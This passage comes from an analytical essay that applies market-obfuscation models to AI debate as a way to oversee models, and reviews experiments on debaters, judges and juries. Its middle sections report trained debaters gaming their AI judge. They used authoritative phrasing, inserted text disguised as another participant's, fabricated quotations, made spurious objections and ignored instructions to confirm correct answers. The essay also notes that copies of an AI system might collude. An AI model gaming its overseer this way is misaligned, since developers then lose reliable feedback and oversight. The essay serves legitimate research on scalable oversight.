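In their simulations with simple frames that buyers can't compare with each other, prices also rise if each new firm brings a new frame. Adding competitors then protects buyers less than the table suggests, because firms no longer have to share frames.

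### Buyers who favour a common format

Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, argue that these models leave out a force in the other direction. A driver might have to choose between three filling stations that charge £1.05 a litre, £4.75 a gallon and £4.76 a gallon. A driver who can't convert litres to gallons can still see that the £4.75 station is cheaper than the £4.76 one, but can't compare the litre price with either. Choosing the £4.75 station is sensible because, if all three prices come from the same distribution, the cheaper of two is lower on average than one picked alone.

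Gaudeul and Sugden turn this into a rule. The buyer finds the most common format, ignores firms that use any other, and takes the cheapest offer in it. If all buyers do this, there is an equilibrium in which every firm uses the same format and charges no more than cost. A firm that switched to another format would sell nothing, and one that raised its price in the common format would lose every customer.

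Firms that share a format undercut each other, so in every equilibrium the paper considers, common formats have competitive prices and unusual ones have higher prices. Buyers who favour common formats therefore do at least as well as those who don't, and have reason to keep doing so in other markets.

But there are other equilibria. If every firm changes its format unpredictably, buyers have no common format to favour and must rely on rough impressions of each price, which lets firms charge more than cost. If only some buyers follow the rule, firms with low prices in the common format can coexist with firms that charge more in unusual formats but have so few customers that they only break even.

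The disagreement with Chioveanu and Zhou stems from different assumptions about how buyers treat an offer they can't compare with any other. Suppose three firms charge slightly different prices, and buyers can compare two of the offers but not the third, which is in a different format. Under Gaudeul and Sugden's rule, the third firm gets no customers. Chioveanu and Zhou's buyers reject the more expensive of the two comparable offers and choose at random between the remaining two, so the third firm gets half the market. Their rule rewards a firm for being hard to compare, and it seems an equally natural way to simplify a choice. Which rule people use is an empirical question, but Crosetto and Gaudeul's earlier finding that consumers view offers in unusual formats less favorably gives some support to Gaudeul and Sugden's.

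### Could a judge do the same with two debaters?

Gaudeul and Sugden's rule needs at least three sellers, because the buyer can tell who left the common format only if the others still share it. With two sellers, the buyer just sees two different formats. Similarly, a judge who gets a calculation from one debater and an analogy from the other can't tell from the styles alone which debater is avoiding comparison.

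The designer can solve this by naming a standard style in advance. In the earlier example, the judge could compare one plain style with each of four technical ones half the time. With assigned sides and a coin toss when comparison failed, accuracy was 75%. If the judge instead sides with the plain argument whenever comparison fails, the true side argues plainly and always wins, because the judge either compares the arguments correctly or favours the plain one. The debate games here and below are new adaptations of the market models.

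The false side can exploit a judge who favours the plain style when the truth is hard to put plainly. If the true side has only technical styles available, the false side argues plainly and wins whenever comparison fails, so accuracy drops to 50%. Tossing a coin whenever comparison fails would instead give 62.5% in those debates. Overall, favouring the plain style is better than tossing a coin if the truth can be put plainly in more than a third of debates. The judge also needs to recognise the style by its content, because a debater can add short words and a friendly tone to an argument that nobody can compare with anything.

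Adding a debater would let the judge use the original rule. Suppose three debaters can each choose an answer, and all tell the truth in the same style. A debater who switched to a lie in another style would lose, because the judge would consider only the other two. A debater who lied in the common style would lose the comparison. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium no matter how large the bonus for winning with a false answer. With two debaters and no standard style, a large enough bonus made lying worthwhile.

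This depends on the debaters competing with each other. If two of the three defend the same false answer as a team, they can agree on a style, and the judge will ignore the honest debater every time. Gaudeul and Sugden likewise suspect that unusual formats survive in the long run only if firms tacitly agree not to copy each other. Copies of the same AI system may reach such agreements more easily than rival firms.

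### Evidence from markets

In laboratory markets, researchers can vary complexity without changing the product. Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, reports two such experiments for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the main one, people played both buyers and sellers. Sellers had to state a single price in some sessions, but in others they could split it into as many as eight or sixteen "sub-prices". Buyers paid more on average when sellers could split the price.

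The CFPB also fitted a model of seller behaviour to the results. In that model, when prices were low, sellers could expect to gain by raising both price and complexity, so pricing at cost was no longer stable. In the other experiment, more competition generally reduced the harm from complexity but did not remove it. This fits Chioveanu and Zhou's persistent markup better than it fits the possibility that more sellers make buyers worse off.

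The laboratory evidence is mixed. Chioveanu and Zhou cite experiments by Kalaycı and Potters, among others, in which buyers made worse choices when products had more attributes or prices had more components. But *Does product complexity matter for competition in experimental retail markets?* (2011) reports no significant effect of product complexity on prices, although complex products may have led people to buy more than they otherwise would. Product complexity may work differently from price complexity, since a buyer who can't evaluate a product can still see what it costs.

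*Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* reports another experiment that bears on whether complexity is a warning sign. Sellers of an identical good chose a price and split it into one, two or three parts. When computers played the buyers according to Carlin's model, expensive sellers chose complex prices more often than cheap ones did, as the model predicts. The evidence for this was weaker with human buyers.

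Real markets involve larger stakes, but cause and effect are harder to separate in them. Chioveanu and Zhou cite Woodward and Hall, who found that American mortgages with the arrangement fee included in the interest rate were better deals on average than those with a separate fee. They also cite Hortaçsu and Syverson, who found that the average price of S&P 500 index funds rose between 1995 and 1999 as the market became less concentrated, even though the funds are nearly identical. New investors who knew little about funds could also have raised the average price, so this is weak evidence that the additional competitors raised prices by adding complexity.

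Structured products are a more elaborate case. A bank sells a household an investment with an attractive headline rate, which it pays only in the best case, and a formula built from derivatives determines the actual payout. In Leamington IFA's *Complex financial products*, a financial adviser's article, an interviewee whose own bank had tried to sell him one calls the complexity "a rent-extraction device". In a 2017 study of around 55,000 such products sold in Europe, Célérier and Vallée found that more complex products tended to have higher headline rates and higher markups for the banks. This resembles Spiegler's sampling market, where firms offer excellent terms in the dimension buyers look at and recover the money elsewhere. The association does not prove that complexity caused the markups, because complex products may also cost more to design and hedge in ways researchers can't fully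 observe.

High prices may also come with persuasive advertising rather than complexity. *Price Competition with Satisficing Consumers* (Papi, 2017) models buyers who stop looking once a price seems satisfactory, and firms that use marketing to raise the price buyers find satisfactory. It cites a study of American mortgages in which lenders that advertised more sold more expensive loans. A judge who stops examining an argument once it seems good enough could be vulnerable in the same way, and a measure of obscurity would not detect this.

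There are fewer examples of markets moving towards clarity. Gaudeul and Sugden describe one on Pricewatch, the comparison site for computer parts where some retailers hid most of the price in the shipping fee. The site required a standard form of shipping with a maximum charge, added a column for the fee, and warned customers about retailers that left it blank. Many retailers then charged and displayed the maximum, which made their prices comparable again. Because the site had to intervene first, this is only partly evidence that buyers can produce a common format by themselves. Such formats can also collapse. For years, traditional airlines included checked bags in the fare by convention, and then several began charging for them at almost the same time.

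In Crosetto and Gaudeul's laboratory markets, buyers' preference for common formats lowered profits only when sellers couldn't see each other's choices. Otherwise, tacit cooperation kept prices high. Such cooperation should matter less in debate, because two debaters who care only about winning have no shared profit to protect.

### When obscurity is a warning sign

In an assigned-sides debate with one plain style and four technical ones, the true side argues plainly and the false side technically. Half of all arguments are then obscure, and every obscure argument is wrong. If the judge finds every pair of different styles equally hard to compare, both sides mix the styles in the same way, so the judge can't tell from the style which side is true.

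If debaters choose their own answers, care only about winning, and face a judge whose default is unbiased, both tell the truth. Each then wins half the time whatever style it argues in, so the model doesn't predict how obscure the arguments will be. Correct but obscure arguments can persist because nothing rewards clarity. If training made arguments harder to follow, a developer could not conclude from this alone that the answers were getting worse.

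If a judge treats obscurity as a warning sign and favours plain arguments, the false side has a reason to argue plainly too, and the sign may stop working. Gu and Wenzel (2020), in *Curbing Obfuscation*, study buyers who refuse anything they can't understand. Firms in their model still add complexity, but the more transparent ones charge higher prices on average, so clarity is a worse sign for the buyer than complexity. A judge may still gain from favouring plain arguments, because a false side that argues plainly can no longer use obscurity to avoid comparison, but the judge can't treat plainness as evidence that an answer is right.

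### When more debaters help

Suppose equal numbers of debaters defend the true and false answers. The true side keeps its arguments clear, and the false side makes its arguments obscure. As in Carlin's model, the judge either follows the whole debate and decides correctly or follows none of it and guesses. If every argument were obscure, the judge would always guess.

The result again depends on how confusion builds up. If each obscure argument adds the same amount of confusion, accuracy is 75% with any number of debaters. If each adds twice as much as the one before, going from two debaters to ten raises accuracy from 83% to 98%, because the five clear arguments prevent most of the overload. If each adds half as much as the one before, accuracy falls from 67% to 52%, because five obscure arguments are almost as confusing as ten. Before training any debaters, an experimenter could test which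 case applies by showing judges debates with different numbers of obscure arguments.

### Predictions for debate

The predictions below apply to debaters who have trained long enough to learn which arguments the judge handles badly. Debaters with less training may show none of these patterns.

| Question | Prediction | Premise it needs | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does obscurity signal a wrong answer? | Yes, if sides are assigned and one style is easier to compare than the rest. No, if all styles are equally hard to compare. | The true side can argue in the easier style, and the judge does not already favour it. | Where one style is easier to compare, false debaters use the harder styles no more often than true ones. |
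| Do more debaters help? | Adding equal numbers to both sides helps only if each obscure argument adds more confusion than the last. | The true side stays clear, and the judge follows either the whole debate or none of it. | Accuracy rises with more debaters although tests showed each obscure argument adding less confusion. |
| Does clarifying the clear style backfire? | Not when sides are assigned. It can if winning with a false answer is worth about three times as much as winning with a true one. | The judge never compares two arguments wrongly. | With sides assigned, accuracy falls after judges learn to compare two plain styles and debaters retrain. |
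| How fast does extra checking help? | Slowly, if the judge picks steps at random. With one bad step in a hundred, ten checks give 55% accuracy and 90% takes 161. | The false side can confine its error to a few steps, and nobody tells the judge where to look. | Ten random checks give accuracy far above 55% against such arguments. |
| Does one universally comparable style suffice? | Yes, when sides are assigned. A style that is comparable with the others 90% of the time gives 95% accuracy. | The true side can make its whole case in that style. | Judges who compared the style reliably in tests often err once debaters have trained against them. |

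## What experiments show about judges and trained debaters

Experimenters have measured how often debate judges are right, but not which pairs of arguments a judge can compare. The predictions about obscure arguments are therefore untested, though several experiments are relevant to the premises behind them. One premise is that debaters trained to win learn to use whatever the judge responds to, including surface features such as length. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

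### What sways an AI judge

Developers already use AI models to grade other models' answers, and these graders have known weaknesses. Pasch (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Ye and colleagues that AI judges tend to prefer answers that are longer, more emotionally neutral or more confidently phrased. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises work by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But the judges also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judges had written them.

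In the debate version of Piccione and Spiegler's model, the judge never makes a wrong comparison, so a judge whose bias leads to wrong comparisons may do worse than the model predicts.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the designer controls the order of the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* showed judges each debate in both orders, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. Length and tone are harder to neutralise because the debaters choose them. A judge's mild preference for long answers may do little harm until training rewards a debater for exploiting it, so measurements on ordinary answers probably understate the problem.

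### Human judges and their first impressions

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and cognitive biases among the reasons human judges might introduce systematic errors into training. The priors correspond to the default in the debate model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is useful here because it records each judge's answer before and after the debate.

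The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One false statement, for example, was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. People who think that supersonic airliners never flew are likely to believe this statement. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a true general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners did fly, and about half to hold the false one. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

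Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The study split its 507 human participants among five experiments, and the percentages for this one are consistent with a group of only 92.

If the first choice is the default, the earlier formula gives

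0.576 = v + (1 − v) · 0.413,

so the chance v of a successful comparison is about 28%. In other words, debate removed 28% of the mistakes the judges would otherwise have made. This is a net figure, because debate also talked some people out of correct answers, which the model does not allow. The experiment can't show why the other comparisons failed. The judges may have found the arguments hard to compare, or may simply have read them carelessly. The 41.3% is also partly a product of the design, since the researchers chose the mix of beliefs, so it does not show how often people's defaults are right in general.

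Judges were right more often when they felt sure of their verdicts. Across this experiment and another in which people went on to discuss the debate, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Judges gave 28% of verdicts with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were correct. A developer could discard hesitant verdicts and train on the rest. But debaters would then gain from making the judge feel sure, and nobody has tested whether confidence would remain a good guide after such training.

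### AI judges that debate makes worse

The same researchers gave the debates to AI judges, which already knew much more about the topics. The table shows the results for AI judges with no implanted belief, beside the human result.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Change in number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | −43% |
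| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | +90% |

Only the results for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The last column shows that the contrast between people and AI is less simple than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 gained only about 6 percentage points, compared with 16 for people, but it had far fewer mistakes to correct and corrected a larger share of them.

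The style model cannot account for Gemma-3-4B's result, because in that model a judge is never less accurate than its default. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, so the debate often led it to switch from a correct answer to a false one. For judges like it, a low chance of comparison is not the main problem, and making arguments easier to compare might not help.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its assigned belief. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret as changes of mind, because the researchers instructed the judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

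AI judges had done better in some older experiments, where they lacked information that the debaters had. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a 2023 design in which only the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but they could show the judge verified quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the story from the judge, and found that debate helped AI judges, though human judges did better. These designs resemble directed checking, in which debaters choose the parts the judge inspects. They provide little evidence about a judge who can see everything but still can't compare two arguments.

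### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

In the coding and logic experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. The critic helped in the three of five pairings where the judge checked the critic's claims. In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from wrong answers, on which the judge's score rose by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4 to 7 on right answers.

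A judge that runs a test the critic suggests on a program is responding to a local feature of the critic's argument. If the judge only notes that the critic disagrees, it is responding to something closer to authority, and a critic can easily exploit it by disagreeing with everything. The critics in this experiment had no reason to do that, since they were untrained and free to agree.

In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge's capability is above some minimum. That minimum can't simply be a matter of how well the judge solves the problems unaided. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate although it solved only 12.5% of its logic problems alone, while gpt-oss-20B did not benefit although it solved 59% of its coding problems. This comparison is rough because the two sets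 of problems differ in difficulty.

### Training against a judge that never changes

None of these experiments trained the debaters against their judge, so they can't show what debaters would learn from such training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to argue assigned sides in debates about stories, and reported that judges became more accurate. The most informative training experiment so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on rewards that another AI model assigns.

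The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. As Alice, the model wrote a solution, and as Bob, it wrote a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that was not trained during the experiment. It read the solution and critique and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers did not give the judge the true answers or use them in training, but kept them for measuring the results.

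They compared this with training Alice alone to satisfy the judge, and with training her on the true answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls as the judge accepts more wrong answers |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

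Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The gap was less than five points, so debate gained only about two. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. A developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so they couldn't count on stopping at the peak.

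To follow the judge's performance, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It shows failures that accuracy can miss. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 90% of both right and wrong solutions is 70% accurate but has an MCC of 0. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

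In economic terms, Alice without a critic is a seller with no rival. The experiment supports the premise that a rival can protect a chooser who makes systematic mistakes. It doesn't show whether the critic protected the judge by making solutions easier to compare, because the judge saw only one solution at a time.

### What Alice and Bob learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to make the judge check less. She used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. She also inserted text made to look as if another participant had written it. About 90% of her solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. During training, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

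The judge was the same model throughout, so the change in Alice's writing must have caused the judge to write less. If writing less also meant checking fewer steps, a debater can influence how many steps the judge samples as well as their quality. The sampling model has no counterpart to this influence on sample size, because the size of the buyer's sample is fixed.

In another experiment, with only a fifth of the training problems, Alice learned to please the judge faster, and this skill carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's exploitable errors are similar across problems, while the mathematics differs. We would expect this if the errors came from surface features, which a debater can add to any argument.

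With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts but no longer showed the more blatant habits. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or not justified, which the judge often found convincing. He also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. Pointing out gaps in the steps draws attention to local features. Complaining about ambiguities resembles the trap in which a debater exploits an unclear definition, although Bob did it only to object to an existing answer.

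Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but almost never by the end. He was rewarded only for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong, and this reward outweighed the instruction. A judge would therefore have learned nothing from the mere fact that he disagreed.

The researchers also instructed Alice to submit wrong answers, an aim that conflicted with winning. Training brought her back to roughly the same peak accuracy as before. In terms of the margin discussed earlier, the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. But an instruction is a weak kind of aim, and the experiment didn't test an aim acquired in earlier training.

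The market models describe equilibria, so it also matters whether training stabilized. Kenton and colleagues had Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and had Bob do the same with Alice. For roughly the first quarter of training, each improved against a fixed opponent. After about 40% of training, the results were fairly stable and showed no clear cycles. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but training may just have failed to find further improvements for either side.

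### Why the critic has a word limit

These results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic, Bob, always wins, training doesn't reward the solver, Alice, for being right. Suppose the judge accepts a right solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Alice then gains a − b on average by being right. If half her solutions are right and Bob wins 99% of debates, this difference is at most two percentage points, so Alice has almost no reason to solve the problem correctly.

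The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit his hidden reasoning. Accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits, but at 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

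The 150-word limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle error when Alice's solution is wrong and he is the honest side. A word limit therefore carries the same risk as banning a style that the honest side relies on. The experiment shows that the limit helped more than it hurt for these problems and this judge, but it doesn't show which errors Bob could have explained with more words.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute much of Bob's advantage to the fact that he sees Alice's solution before he writes. Bob needs only one critique that works, while Alice has to prepare for every possible one. The style model also gives the second speaker an advantage. But a judge that prefers longer arguments would produce the same result here, so Bob's success is not evidence of incomparable styles.

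A further test examined whether Bob could recognise the truth but not convey it. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to classify them correctly. The information was therefore available to Bob but hard to convey, as in the consumer models but not in obfuscated arguments. The test doesn't fully distinguish the two situations, because Bob could recognise a wrong answer without being able to locate the faulty step. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from it, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

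Two attempts to help the judge without using a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, Alice had to present her solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without this format. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format left Alice less capacity for the mathematics.

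The second failure is a reason for caution about proposals to impose a standard style. The style model assumes that either side can use any format without any disadvantage, and the experiment suggests that this assumption can fail. The experiment leaves open whether an easily compared style would help in a debate, because it had no opponent and didn't measure whether the numbered steps made solutions easier to compare.

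### Critics that learned to mislead the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse.

A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates. For illustration, suppose half of all solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes it 80% accurate. After the critic has learned to mislead it, the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy has fallen to 64% and its MCC from 0.60 to 0.38, but a right solution is still 28 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for being right. This is why the solver's accuracy and the judge's accuracy need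 separate measurements.

Kenton and colleagues think the difference lies mainly in how hard the problems were. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and their model had already nearly mastered both solving them and judging solutions. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had much to learn about both tasks.

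This explanation is plausible because a critic who must attack every solution can win honestly only when the solution is wrong. If 95% of solutions are right, that is one debate in twenty, and any further wins have to come from misleading the judge. But the word limit could account for part of the difference, since Bob also misled the judge when he had no limit. To find out, someone would have to run both sets of problems with the same models and the same limit.

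In both experiments, critics rewarded for winning learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses, at least under some rules. This is the premise that matters most for the consumer models. Neither experiment tested whether critics choose styles that prevent comparison, as firms choose formats in Piccione and Spiegler's model.

### Imitating training by selection

Training is expensive, so in a 2026 experiment the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it by selecting from many AI-written answers and arguments. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, this took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

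A debater's policy is then a set of probabilities over what it has already written. To strengthen the solver, the researchers calculate what would happen if it drew n of its N solutions at random, with replacement, and submitted the one most likely to win. The solution that ranks r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution that does best with the judge has an 18% chance of being selected, up from 2% with a single draw. The same method strengthens the critic by favoring critiques that make the solver lose.

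On coding problems, selecting solutions to persuade a judge without a critic made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Strengthening the critic as well made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy on coding problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles. If this held generally, competition between debaters would matter less than the consumer models suggest, because adding a critic would be enough without strengthening it.

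The evidence is too limited for that conclusion. The main results come from 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as the critic gets stronger. Selecting among 50 samples also can't produce a tactic that none of them contains, but training can develop one over many steps. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. A fixed critic may be adequate against a slightly improved solver but not against one that has had thousands of training steps to find the critic's blind spots.

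The debaters in the Arcadia Alignment experiment also couldn't reason privately before writing. Critics often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge distrusted them. This supports the earlier point that a warning helps only if the judge believes it, and shows that critics can lose credibility through honest mistakes.

### Whether another round helps

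The style model predicts that a longer debate helps the true side, but the evidence on extra rounds is mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

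Kenton and colleagues found that the effect of letting Alice reply to Bob's critique depended on the judge. With the ordinary judge, the reply brought no advantage. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. When there was only a critique to read, Bob easily swayed this judge with fabricated quotations from Alice's solution. Adding Alice's reply made the judge's performance more stable and brought her final accuracy close to what she achieved with the stronger judge.

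The reply may have helped because it let Alice correct Bob's made-up claims, as the model would suggest. But her replies also used capital letters and accusations, so the experiment can't show whether the judge compared the arguments better or Alice just matched Bob's shouting. The researchers saw the judge return to the mathematical details, which is some evidence for better comparison.

### Juries

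*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* discusses work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge might reduce this risk.

Diversity matters because adding judges who share a weakness makes an exploit more reliable. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 61% of the time and a majority of seven 66%. But if a trained debater finds a kind of argument on which each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%.

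A mixed jury can avoid this if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose each judge is wrong 80% of the time on one kind of argument and 10% of the time on all others. If three judges share a weakness and a debater targets it, the majority is wrong 90% of the time. If each has a different weakness, the debater can target only one judge at a time, and the majority is wrong 15% of the time. Similarly, a seller whose buyers are confused by different formats cannot confuse most of them with a single format.

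The experiment provides partial support. Among people, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing. Discussions between a person and two AI models didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

The makeup of an AI jury mattered more than its size. When seven different judges deliberated after a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The varied judges differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

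Copies of the same judge tended to conform to the majority. In groups of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. Requiring agreement made the groups less accurate, and increasing their size from three to seven did not reliably help. Independent votes therefore seem safer than discussion when the judges are alike, though the votes will still reflect any weakness the judges share.

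None of these juries faced debaters trained to persuade it. The debaters defended statements the researchers had written and didn't know what the judges believed. The results therefore describe how juries handle typical arguments, but a jury's value in training depends on how it handles the arguments debaters would learn to choose.
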